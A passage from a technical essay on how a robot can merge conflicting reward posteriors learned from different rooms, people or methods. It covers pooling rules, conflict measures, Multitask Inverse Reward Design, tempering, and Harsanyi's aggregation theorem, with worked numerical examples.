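Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, doubt that the theorem gives much support to this pool. The harmonic pool, proportional to p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂), gives the same correct answer, and so does a rule that checks only which possibilities the other source has ruled out. Also, a source that reports its probability for every combination has in effect revealed its evidence, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence and update on it. This last point is especially strong for a robot, which usually has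 the proxies stored.

### One room after another

A robot that learns over several years will probably not wait until it has seen every room before it merges anything. Suppose a third environment, the garden, gives the posterior (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), and the robot merges two posteriors first and then merges the result with the third, using equal weights each time. The probability of "speed" then depends on the order:

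| Order | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, workshop, garden | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen, garden, workshop | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Workshop, garden, kitchen | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

With either pool, the last room has a weight of 1/2 and the earlier rooms have 1/4 each. When the workshop comes last, both pools make "care" the most probable reward, but in the other two orders "speed" is more probable than "care". The robot can stop the order from mattering by giving the second room a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4, and so on, as long as it remembers how many rooms its current belief covers. With the product rule, the robot doesn't need this count, because multiplying likelihoods gives the same result in any order.

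Order causes a subtler problem when sources report on different questions. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine that you are 40% confident that a candidate will win an election and then read a columnist who is 80% confident. After merging the two numbers, you adjust your other beliefs to fit the new one by Jeffrey conditioning, which changes none of your probabilities conditional on the candidate winning or losing. Then you read a second columnist on a different question. The order in which you read the columns should not affect your final beliefs.

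Suppose the robot starts from the common prior (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) that the owner wants only speed, only care, or both. A friend of the owner is 90% sure that the owner wants speed, possibly with care, and a neighbour is 90% sure that the owner wants care, possibly with speed. If the robot averages each reported probability with its own current one, it reaches (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) when it hears the friend first and (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) when it hears the neighbour first. If it multiplies instead, it reaches (0.15, 0.15, 0.69) in either order. Multiplication weights the rewards that fit a report by 0.9 and the rest by 0.1, whatever the robot currently believes. With averaging, the weights depend on the robot's current probability, which the previous report has changed.

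Pettigrew and Weisberg show that multiplication is the only rule with this property among all rules that have four minimal properties, which the standard rules share. But multiplying this way treats the friend's 90% as pure evidence, as if the friend had started at even odds. If the friend started from the common prior, under which the owner wants speed with probability 0.60, the robot should divide out that prior before multiplying.

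Multiplying beliefs also gives the wrong result when the same sources merge repeatedly. In an example from *Geometric Pooling*, two people each toss a coin, merge their beliefs about its bias, toss again and merge again. One sees heads and then tails, and the other sees tails twice. If they multiply their beliefs each time, they count the first two tosses twice and end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses instead of one in four. The geometric pool keeps the correct proportion of one in four, but with only the confidence that two tosses would justify.

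The product rule can get both right. After the first merger, the merged belief is the new common prior, so dividing by it in the next merger removes the repeated tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest that 50 people who always pool geometrically with equal weights could instead recover the lost confidence by each counting each of their own tosses 50 times before pooling. Robots that merge their beliefs every night would need one of these corrections.

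### Features that should stay independent

Three possible rewards are too few for a meaningful test of independence, so suppose the owner may also want neither speed nor care. Using numbers from Pennock and Wellman, one source gives each of the two wants a probability of 0.5, and another gives speed 0.8 and care 0.6. Both sources treat the two wants as independent. A linear pool with equal weights gives speed a probability of 0.65, care 0.55, and both together 0.365, but independence would require 0.358. The gap is small but systematic. If the robot thinks that one source is right but does not know which, learning that the owner wants speed gives it a reason to put more trust in the second source, which also gives care a higher probability. The robot should then think it more likely that the owner wants care.

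The geometric pool keeps these two wants independent here, but it can make them dependent when a third feature depends on both. Suppose the kitchen and workshop sources agree that the owner wants speed with probability 0.5 and, independently, care with probability 0.5. If the owner wants both, the kitchen source is 90% sure that the owner minds noise, and the workshop source is 90% sure that the owner does not. Otherwise, both sources give an even chance that the owner minds noise. The geometric pool lowers the probability that the owner wants both speed and care from 0.25 to 0.17, and the product rule with a uniform prior lowers it to 0.11. Under both rules, the two wants are no longer independent. This too is defensible if the evidence is separate, since two strong but conflicting findings about noise are less surprising if the owner does not want both speed and care.

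Genest and Wagner published a theorem in 1987 showing that almost every rule has this problem. Suppose there are at least five possibilities, and the ratio between the merged probabilities of any two depends only on the probabilities the sources assign to those two. Then no rule that uses more than one source preserves every independence on which the sources agree. Dietrich and List respond that some independences are numerical coincidences, and that only those that reflect the causal structure of the problem are worth preserving.

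The geometric pool does preserve one useful kind of independence. Pennock and Wellman prove that if every source believes a feature is independent of all the others once the robot knows a few neighbouring features, the pool has the same property. A robot that tracks dozens of features can therefore store its beliefs as a sparse network and merge them much faster than by going through every combination of features. The same argument works for the product rule if the common prior has the same structure.

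### Which axioms a reward learner needs

The statistician Dennis Lindley and others described an alternative to choosing a merging rule by its axioms. It starts with a single reasoner who has a prior of their own and treats the sources' posteriors as data:

P(θ | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(p₁, …, pₙ | θ) · P(θ).

Such a reasoner is called a supra-Bayesian. Dietrich objects that a group's beliefs should not depend on an outside observer. This is a fair point about juries, but a robot that merges its own posteriors is itself the observer. Dietrich and List raise a more practical difficulty: someone has to specify how probable every possible set of posteriors is under every reward. A robot with models of its designers can do part of this. If the models are right and the evidence is separate, the calculation reduces to the product rule.

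A supra-Bayesian can have good reasons to violate individualwise Bayesianity. If the robot suspects its model of how the owner writes kitchen rewards is faulty, it should update more on a remark it interprets directly than on the same remark interpreted through that model. Dietrich and List also accept that the axiom is no longer compelling when the sources' evidence is correlated.

The fractional powers that some robots use for partly shared evidence violate both Bayesian axioms. With two sources and a power of 3/4, the owner's remark counts as 2.3 to 1 if one source includes it and 5.2 to 1 if both do. It should count as 3 to 1 in both cases. But the axioms describe evidence that is either entirely shared or entirely separate, and fractional powers are for cases in between, so this objection is not decisive.

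When one owner writes a separate proxy for each room, individualwise Bayesianity is the most important of the six axioms. It guarantees that a proxy has the same effect whether the robot reads it before or after merging. Unanimity preservation is wrong here because the rooms provide separate evidence. The robot can do without marginalisation if it merges its most detailed list of rewards and groups them afterwards.

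External Bayesianity matters most when several models interpret the same proxies, because any new evidence then applies to all of them. A linear pool with updated weights satisfies it if one of the models is right, and a geometric pool satisfies it with fixed weights. Eventwise independence makes more sense when the sources are people with different aims, each entitled to a say on each question, than when they are rooms that provide different evidence about one person.

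Engineers can also use the axioms to check software. For a robot that uses the product rule, they can add the owner's remark to the kitchen source before merging, then repeat the run and add the remark after merging instead. Both runs should put "speed" at 0.396. If one returns 0.663, the program has probably counted the remark twice.

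## What to do when the beliefs conflict

The product rule and the two pools return an answer no matter how badly the posteriors contradict each other. A robot should therefore measure the conflict before merging them, and it needs another method when the conflict is severe.

### Measuring the conflict

Suppose the robot has evidence A from one room and B from another. Averaged over the common prior p₀, the probability of A is

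P(A) = Σ P(A | θ) p₀(θ),

and the probability of B has the same form. If the evidence is conditionally independent, the probability of both together is

P(A, B) = Σ P(A | θ) P(B | θ) p₀(θ).

The conflict ratio compares this joint probability with the product of the separate ones:

R = P(A, B) / (P(A) P(B)).

Bayes' rule gives P(A | θ) = P(A) p_A(θ) / p₀(θ), where p_A is the posterior from A alone, and likewise for B. Substituting both into the joint probability cancels P(A) and P(B), which leaves

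R = Σ p_A(θ) p_B(θ) / p₀(θ).

The product rule already divides by this total when it rescales, so the robot gets the ratio R without extra computation. In the two-room example, R is 0.0875 + 0.0875 + 0.3125, or about 0.49. R also equals P(B | A) / P(B), so reading the kitchen proxy makes the workshop proxy about half as probable as before.

Sources that agree usually have a ratio R above 1, such as 1.2 when both report (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If one source has learned nothing, its posterior equals the prior and R is 1, whatever the other source reports. Posteriors can therefore differ widely without conflicting, as when only one of two test tracks is wet. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of evidence with different ambiguities leave less ambiguity together than either leaves alone, assuming the models behind them are right.

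A ratio far below 1 suggests that a model is wrong, because correct models rarely produce such a low ratio. Any pair of findings with a ratio of r or less has a joint probability of at most r·P(A)P(B), and the products P(A)P(B) sum to one over all possible pairs. So if the models are right, the chance of a ratio of r or less is at most r. A ratio of 0.49 may be ordinary, but a ratio of 0.01 or less should occur in at most 1 in 100 cases.

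Cosmologists use the same ratio to decide whether to combine measurements from different telescopes. *Bayesian evidence as a tool for comparing datasets* (Marshall, Rajguru and Slosar, 2008) interprets it as the factor by which the data change the odds that all the measurements share one set of parameters rather than each having its own. *Quantifying tensions in cosmological parameters* (Handley and Lemos, 2019) objects that R compares probabilities of data, not of models, and interprets it as the change in our confidence in one dataset after seeing the other. The first interpretation still works for a robot that can state both hypotheses. For example, the robot might compare the hypothesis that one reward lies behind both proxies with the alternative that each room has its own reward, drawn separately from the prior. If it starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a single reward, a ratio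 of 0.49 reduces them to almost 10 to 1.

With continuous weights, R depends on how wide the prior is. Take two normal posteriors for one weight, centred on 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1. If the prior is uniform over a range of 20, R is 0.10. If the range is 200, R is 1.03, though the posteriors are practically the same. Handley and Lemos point out that a wide prior can hide a conflict but not create one, so they recommend suspicion if any reasonable prior gives a ratio well below 1. They also propose a corrected measure, the suspiciousness S:

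log S = log R − (D_A + D_B − D_AB).

Each D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to a posterior, which measures how much that evidence narrowed the belief. In the example, log S is −3.5 with either prior. If the posteriors are normal, log S can be converted into the probability that correct models would disagree at least this much by chance, which is 0.5% here.

*When precise inference is wrong* (Breitman, 2026) tests this measure on simulated radio observations of the early universe. Breitman analysed them with the model that had generated them and with a simpler model that lacked a class of galaxies. The simpler model fitted the data well and usually passed a standard test of fit, but its conclusions about the galaxies were wrong. When Breitman compared different parts of the data, the suspiciousness revealed a conflict of about 3.4 standard deviations under the simpler model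 and none under the correct one. A robot could likewise split the evidence from a single room and compare the halves. This comparison needs informative data, though. When Breitman applied it to real measurements that gave only upper limits, they were too weak to reveal a wrong model.

### Conflict or a rare case

A low ratio does not identify the faulty source. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, added −log₂ R as a measure of conflict to a program for diagnosing muscle diseases. They asked the expert who had built its medical model for a set of normal findings, and were surprised by a conflict of 23.3, which meant the findings were about ten million times less probable together than the product of their separate probabilities. Because the total is a sum of local conflicts, the researchers could trace it to a single wrong value, 200 microvolts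 instead of 540. Correcting that value lowered the conflict to −1.5. A robot with several proxies from each room could use the same decomposition to separate conflict among the kitchen proxies from conflict between the kitchen and the workshop.

An unusual truth can also produce a low ratio. Jensen and colleagues count a conflict as explained away by a hypothesis H if

R · P(H | A, B) / P(H) > 1.

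For "both" in the two-room example, this is 0.49 × 0.64 / 0.20 = 1.56. The two proxies look odd together only because the robot thought the owner was fairly unlikely to want both things.

The explanation can still be wrong. In the motor example, the workshop posterior nearly rules out the true reward, and the product rule gives that reward a probability of 0.04%. Yet the conflict ratio is 0.41, hardly lower than before, and "both" again explains the conflict. The check cannot detect a mistake that some other reward on the robot's list explains well.

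Checking sources in pairs can also miss a conflict, as Marshall and colleagues note. Suppose three rewards are equally likely and each of three rooms rules out a different one. Every pair of rooms has a ratio of 0.75, but the ratio for all three is zero because together they rule out every reward.

### Cake or toast

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations for why Alice says she prefers avocado toast but chooses cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and choose cake in moments of weakness. The robot cannot tell whether to trust the method that learns from her words or the one that learns from her choices.

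Multiplying can then produce confident nonsense. Suppose the robot also considers a third possibility, that Alice wants pasta, and starts with all three equally likely:

| | toast | cake | pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior from her words | 0.98999 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Posterior from her choices | 0.00001 | 0.98999 | 0.01 |
| Product rule | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Geometric pool | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
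| Linear pool | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |

The product rule makes the robot 83% sure of pasta, even though each method gave pasta only a 1% chance. Toast and cake each have one likelihood so small that their products fall below pasta's, and rescaling the products to sum to 1 then gives pasta most of the probability. The same arithmetic sensibly raised "both" to 0.64 in the two-room example, but the conflict ratio there was 0.49. Here it is 0.00036, and correct models would produce a ratio this low at most once in about 2,800 cases. Unless the robot is extremely sure of its models, it should conclude that one of them has failed.

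People's words and choices diverge in practice. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw only a person's choices predicted 74% of their later choices, against 71% for an agent that saw only the instructions. Choices worked better for about half of the participants and instructions for about a quarter, so no fixed rule about which to trust would suit everyone. The participants could not settle the matter themselves, because they picked the better agent no more often than chance. When the instructions and choices conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions.

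Some apparent conflicts come from the robot's features, not from the person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who stated how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated responses. Participants who cared more about a quality tended to prefer models that other people judged to be good at it. Simple text measures of the same quality showed no such link with their preferences. A robot that relied on those measures would conclude that people contradict themselves.

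### What the merged belief should contain

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that when two rewards conflict, the robot should retreat to a broader distribution over reward functions. The shape of that distribution should depend on what the robot will do next. The robot has to act now but may learn more later, so it should ask useful questions and avoid closing off options. The paper derives four desirable properties for the distribution from these aims.

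If each weight has a small, independent chance of being wrong, then at least one of the two rewards is probably right about any weight on which they disagree. The merged belief should therefore give some probability to every feature-by-feature mixture, meaning every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other. If the two rewards disagree on ten weights, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these mixtures.

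The merged belief should also give some probability to intermediate trade-offs. Suppose Alice can book flights that cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. She says she wants the shortest, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, but her past bookings suggest −9 and −1. Mixing the two sets of weights feature by feature adds (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), which both favour the $2 flight. But if an hour is worth between $1.33 and $3 to her, the $6 flight is best, and none of these weights would pick it. A robot that considers only mixtures would therefore never ask her about that flight.

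Informativeness requires a narrower belief, because one that includes every reward gives no guidance. The strong version requires that if both input rewards lead to the same amount of some feature, every reward in the merged belief does too. For example, if both lead the robot to use soap on the dishes, it should not need to ask about soap. The medium version applies only when the two rewards lead to the same expected amount of every feature, and the weak version only when all the feature mixtures do.

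The last desirable property is balance between behaviours, meaning that rewards drawn from the merged belief should produce each input's behaviour about equally often. A reward should not dominate the other just because its numbers are larger.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Averaging reward weights ignores what the weights make the robot do. Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), the paper's main proposal, mixes behaviours instead and then looks for rewards that explain the mixture. To draw one reward from the merged belief, the robot takes these steps:

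1. Draw a mixing proportion b between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. For each one, choose the first input reward with probability b and the second otherwise, and act noisily rationally under it.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set, as if a single person had produced it.

Repeating this many times gives a sample of rewards. The experiments used a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5. About 41% of the proportions drawn from it fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so many simulated sets consist almost entirely of one behaviour.

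A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", chooses among all the feature mixtures in step 2 instead of only the two inputs.

The paper proves two theorems about MIRD. Let F¹ and F² be the feature expectations under the two input rewards. Theorem 1 states that every reward in the merged belief leads to feature expectations

F = bF¹ + (1 − b)F²

for some b between 0 and 1. A fraction b of the simulated trajectories comes from the first reward, so the whole set has these feature expectations on average. The method in step 3, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, returns a reward whose noisily optimal policy has the same feature expectations as the demonstrations. The two facts together give the theorem, as long as there are enough trajectories for chance variation to average out. If F¹ and F² agree on a feature, so does every mixture of them, which gives MIRD the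 strong version of informativeness.

Theorem 2 states that following any reward in the belief earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two inputs. True reward is linear in the feature expectations, so a mixture's true reward is a weighted average of the two inputs' true rewards, with weight b on the first and 1 − b on the second. This average is never lower than the smaller of the two.

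This guarantee is modest, since the worse input may be terrible. It also applies only to a robot that draws one reward from the belief and follows it. A robot that maximises expected reward plans with the mean weights, which may lead to behaviour that no reward in the belief would produce.

The paper compares MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods. The additive method sums the two weight vectors. The Gaussian method treats each input as the true reward plus normal noise. Two methods take random weighted averages, one of the inputs and the other of the feature mixtures. The last method gives all the feature mixtures equal probability.

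| Method | Strongest version of informativeness | Feature mixtures | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Medium | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Averages of the inputs | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Averages of the mixtures | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Equal probability for all mixtures | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
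| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The flight example shows a weakness of MIRD that is missing from the table. With an even mix, half of the simulated trips take the one-hour flight and half take the nine-hour flight. A single noisily rational traveller would choose this way, avoiding the two flights in between, only if they enjoyed both expense and long journeys. MIRD would therefore infer positive weights for dollars and hours. These weights reproduce the mixture among the original four flights, but a robot that used them elsewhere would favour a $20 flight that takes 20 hours.

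Both theorems hold only in the environment where the robot simulates the trajectories. The robot should therefore simulate trajectories for the third room before entering it, instead of reusing rewards that MIRD inferred in the kitchen.

### The Cooking experiments

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small grid world with some flour. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. It cannot undo any of these steps.

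The robot plans so as to preserve option value, meaning its ability to do well later under whichever reward turns out to be true. The researchers adapted a 2019 method by Alexander Turner and others. Let Q_r(s, a) be the total future reward, under reward r, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The impact of an action is the average loss it causes compared with doing nothing:

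Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)].

The expectation is over the merged belief. The robot then takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a),

where Q uses expected reward and λ sets how cautious the robot is. The original method subtracts the penalty from the reward itself, which discourages whole plans that end in an irreversible step. The adapted version lets the robot start on such a plan and stop just before that step. Unless otherwise noted, λ was 1, and the researchers ran every test with five random seeds.

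In one setting, one input reward gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 points for toast, and both gave 1 point for pasta. In another setting, both inputs favoured cake. One was written by hand and gave it 1 point, while the other gave it about 0.1 points, which an algorithm had inferred from a cake somebody had already left in the kitchen.

| Method | One input favours cake, the other toast | Both inputs favour cake |
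|---|---|---|
| Additive | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Averages of the inputs | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| Averages of the mixtures | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| Equal probability for all mixtures | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| Gaussian | Keeps the flour | Does not make cake |

The middle column served as two tests with opposite right answers. If each weight may be wrong independently, the 3 points for cake and the 3 points for toast may both be mistakes, in which case Alice wants pasta. The robot should therefore keep the flour, and it does so under the methods that include all the feature mixtures. If the robot instead trusts whatever the inputs agree on, it should make dough, because neither input leads to pasta and both cake and toast need dough. No method can pass both tests, because the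 robot cannot both keep the flour and use it. The right choice depends on which kind of error seems more likely, which no merging method can determine.

A rough calculation shows why the robot keeps the flour when all four mixtures are equally probable. One of them rewards only pasta. Making dough rules out pasta, so its impact is about 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 points. Cake and toast each have an average reward of 1.5 points, and with a discount factor of 0.98, waiting one step loses 2% of that, or 0.03 points. This is less than the impact of making dough, so the robot keeps waiting until it learns something new.

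Under the Gaussian method, the robot never bakes, even though both inputs give cake a positive weight. The merged belief about that weight has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the probability that cake is bad is about 22%. From this weight alone, the expected harm of baking is about 0.09 points, whereas waiting one more step loses about 0.01, so the robot keeps waiting. The standard deviation comes from the noise level that the researchers chose, not from any disagreement between the inputs. If both inputs had given cake exactly 1 point, the probability that cake is bad would still have been 8%. If they had given it 10 points and 1 point, the same ratio in larger units, the probability would have been practically zero.

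In the test of balance, where a larger reward for toast competed with a smaller one for cake, the additive method always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF did best, but they sometimes did nothing instead of making dough. If all the simulated trajectories happen to make toast, inverse reinforcement learning may give dough a negative weight, and the robot then avoids making it. MIRD-IF did slightly worse than MIRD because two of its four mixtures lead to toast and only one leads to cake.

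These experiments illustrate the methods well but give little evidence of how they would perform in a real kitchen. The grid world is tiny, the robot knows exactly how it works, and MIRD needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for each reward it samples. The researchers left active learning, one of the methods' two intended uses, to future work. Bajgar and colleagues and Baur and colleagues have since made Bayesian reward inference practical in larger tasks, but neither method broadens its belief when sources conflict.

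MIRD also takes two single reward functions as inputs, while the robot in the two-room example has two posteriors. The robot could draw one reward from each posterior before every run of MIRD to preserve its uncertainty. But it would lose the inference that the owner probably wants both speed and care, because MIRD never treats two sources as separate evidence about one reward. MIRD is therefore better suited to severe conflicts such as Alice's than to mild ones.

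### How wrong a model can be

Small errors in a model need not cause much harm. Villin and colleagues consider a robot that learns from an expert whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, for instance because the robot assumed the wrong noise level. The learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert performs, apart from the usual estimation error. The expert's own loss grows with the square of the mismatch.

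Larger errors can produce the conflict that the ratio detects. *Human irrationality* describes a short-sighted person in a grid world who walks to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. If the two rewards swapped places, the robot would conclude the opposite from the same person's behavior, and the two posteriors would conflict.

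*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* derives exact conditions that determine which errors the standard models of behaviour tolerate. It also argues that nobody will ever eliminate all such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

Some approaches assume that the robot will be unsure whenever its reward estimate is badly wrong. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking (2026)* lowers an action's score when its networks or human annotators disagree about the action's value. Alice's case violates this assumption, because each of the two methods is confident and at least one is wrong. The robot may then be able to detect the error only by comparing the sources.

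### Weakening the evidence

When statisticians doubt a model, they often apply the same fractional powers used to discount partly shared evidence, and they call this tempering. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains why some correction is necessary. As data accumulate, the posterior from a wrong model still narrows, but around the parameters whose predictions come closest to the data, and those parameters may be far from the truth.

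Tempering widens the posterior but does not move it to the right place. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, recount that with plenty of data and a fixed power, tempering changes the posterior's variance but not its mean. They also call the choice of power an open question. In their simulations with a wrong model, two versions of cross-validation chose powers that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. With such powers, the posterior in effect stops narrowing as n grows.

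Tempering fails especially clearly for Alice. If all the rewards start out equally likely, raising every likelihood to the same power never changes which reward is most probable. Pasta remains the most probable, at 0.61 with a power of 1/2 and 0.47 with a power of 1/4.

The powers can differ between sources. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) suggests learning them from past cases in which the truth became known, which often gives some sources no weight. This method would help a robot that could check its predictions about many people like Alice, but not one that has just met her.

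Jewson also reviews methods that replace the log-likelihood with a different loss. Under the usual rule, a single observation with near-zero probability under the model can outweigh many others. Some alternative losses limit this influence. But a loss, unlike a probability, has no natural scale, so the user must also decide how quickly the belief should narrow.

### Letting the robot doubt its models

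The robot can infer the strength of the evidence instead of fixing it in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers β, the noise parameter in the model of the person, together with the reward. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate rewards includes the distance to the table. All of them explain the push badly, so the robot infers a low β and learns little from the push. With a fixed β, the robot would have had to attribute the push to one of those rewards.

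A simplified version of this idea shows how the conflict ratio can choose between merging rules. Suppose each source's model fails independently with probability ε, and that a failed model's evidence contains no information about the reward but is equally probable overall. The merged belief is then

p(θ) ∝ (1 − ε)² R · p_AB(θ) + ε(1 − ε)(p_A(θ) + p_B(θ)) + ε² p₀(θ),

where p_AB is the result of the product rule. The terms correspond to both models working, only one working, and neither working. When R is close to 1, the product rule dominates. When R is tiny, the result is close to the linear pool with equal weights.

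With ε = 0.05, the product rule keeps 82% of the weight in the two-room example, and the probability of "both" falls only from 0.64 to 0.57. For Alice, the product rule keeps just 0.3% of the weight, and the merged belief is about 0.49 for toast, 0.49 for cake and 0.02 for pasta. The method therefore combines the evidence when the rooms are compatible and leaves the AI uncertain when they are not. It needs only one extra number, ε, but this has to be estimated from how often the models have failed. The merged belief would also be too confident if one misunderstanding affected both sources.

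In the motor example, where the ratio gives little warning, the rule raises the true reward from 0.04% to only 7%. Bobu and colleagues describe this limit as fundamental. A person may want something that isn't on the robot's list, while a reward that is on the list still explains their behaviour quite well. This will happen more often as the list gets richer. Only more varied evidence can show that something is missing, because eventually no single reward on the list explains all of it.

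When that happens, the robot needs a new reward to consider rather than a better mixture of the old ones. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy (2021)*, the robot detects a missing goal when its inferred β is below a threshold for every goal it knows. It then learns a new goal and adds it to its list. The household robot would not yet notice that "quiet" is missing, since "care" explains the slow workshop proxy well. It could find out if the owner still slowed it down in a room with nothing to break.

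## When the designers want different things

So far, one owner has written both proxies. Suppose instead that a cook wrote the kitchen proxy and a carpenter who shares the robot wrote the workshop proxy. Both posteriors can then be right, and the robot has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

### A belief is not a compromise

The product rule would still make the robot 64% confident that its owner wants both speed and care, though no such owner exists. The error grows when one person supplies more evidence. If the cook writes a second proxy, as informative as the first, the product rule lowers the probability of "care" from 18% to 2%. The robot now almost ignores what the carpenter probably wants, though the new evidence was only about the cook.

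The linear pool does better. A risk-neutral robot maximizes expected reward, so it plans with the mean reward weights. These are the same whether it averages two people's rewards or two posteriors. It therefore acts the same way whether it serves two people equally or assigns a 50% chance to each person's posterior describing its only owner.

The two cases differ when the robot can ask questions. Suppose hurrying gives 1 point to someone who wants speed, gentle work gives 1 point to someone who wants care, and a middle course gives 0.6 points to either. A robot with one owner, who it thinks is equally likely to want speed or care, takes the middle course, but it could gain 0.4 points by asking which the owner wants. A robot that serves both a cook who wants speed and a carpenter who wants care also takes the middle course, but it gains nothing by asking because it already knows what they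 want. If the one owner says "hurry up", the first robot should hurry, but if the cook says it to the shared robot, that robot has no new reason to neglect the carpenter.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities that everyone accepts, and it makes three assumptions:

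1. Each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
2. The planner, here the robot, also ranks them by expected utility.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

The planner's utility function must then have the form

U₀ = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ + c,

where c is a constant. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but others have since supplied correct ones. The idea is to write each person's utilities for the possible outcomes in a column and the planner's in another. If the planner's column were not a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, linear algebra would supply two lotteries that are equally good for every person but not for the planner.

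This rules out some attractive ideas about fairness, such as scoring each outcome by the worse-off person's utility. Suppose the robot can also do nothing, which is worth 0 to both people. Flipping a coin between hurrying and gentle work gives the cook and the carpenter 0.5 points each on average. So does taking the middle course with probability 5/6 and otherwise doing nothing. A robot using this rule gives the coin flip 0 and the other lottery 0.5, which violates Pareto indifference.

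A robot could instead judge each option by the worse-off person's expected utility. It would then treat the two lotteries alike, but it would prefer the coin flip to either hurrying or working gently, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. Peter Diamond defended this preference in 1967, arguing that a coin flip gives both people a chance. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) briefly surveys the long debate about the theorem's ethical meaning, which includes this objection.

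The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Pareto indifference even allows negative weights, so a robot that likes to frustrate the carpenter can satisfy it. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a very general version in which stronger Pareto conditions make the weights positive. One such condition requires the planner to prefer an option if someone prefers it and nobody objects. These conditions still don't determine how large each weight should be, and "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has put the utilities on a common scale, for example by range normalisation.

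Harsanyi thought equal weights followed from rationality. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes the argument that someone with an equal chance of being put in anyone's place would choose to maximise average utility. But the equal chance is itself an ethical assumption.

### When designers also disagree about the facts

McCarthy and colleagues use the same mathematics to derive linear pooling for beliefs. But if the robot averages the designers' beliefs and values separately, then maximises expected utility with the results, it can reject a plan that every designer supports.

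Suppose a robot can cross a bridge. If the bridge is dry, crossing leads to outcome A, which is worth +1 to designer 1 and −1 to designer 2. If it is wet, crossing leads to outcome B, which is worth −1 to designer 1 and +1 to designer 2. Each designer thinks there is an 80% chance that the bridge is in the state they prefer, and crossing also subtracts 0.1 from each designer's reward.

| | Probability that the bridge is dry | Value of crossing if dry | Value of crossing if wet | Expected value of crossing |
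|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| Designer 2 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Averaged beliefs and values | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both designers want the robot to cross, but it does not cross. A different rule for merging the beliefs would not help, because the averaged value of crossing is −0.1 in either state.

Unequal weights help only if they favour the same designer twice. If v is the weight on designer 1's values and w is the weight on designer 1's beliefs, crossing is worth

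0.6(2v − 1)(2w − 1) − 0.1.

If each designer's beliefs and values get the same weight (v = w), the robot crosses only if one designer has more than 70% of the weight. If the penalty for crossing is 0.59 instead of 0.1, both designers still expect a net gain, though only of 0.01, but the robot crosses only if a single designer has over 99% of the weight on both beliefs and values.

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves a general result of this kind. The proof assumes that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, that its values depend only on their values, and that it adopts any belief they all share. If the group's decisions must also be Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another, the group has to copy one member's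 beliefs.

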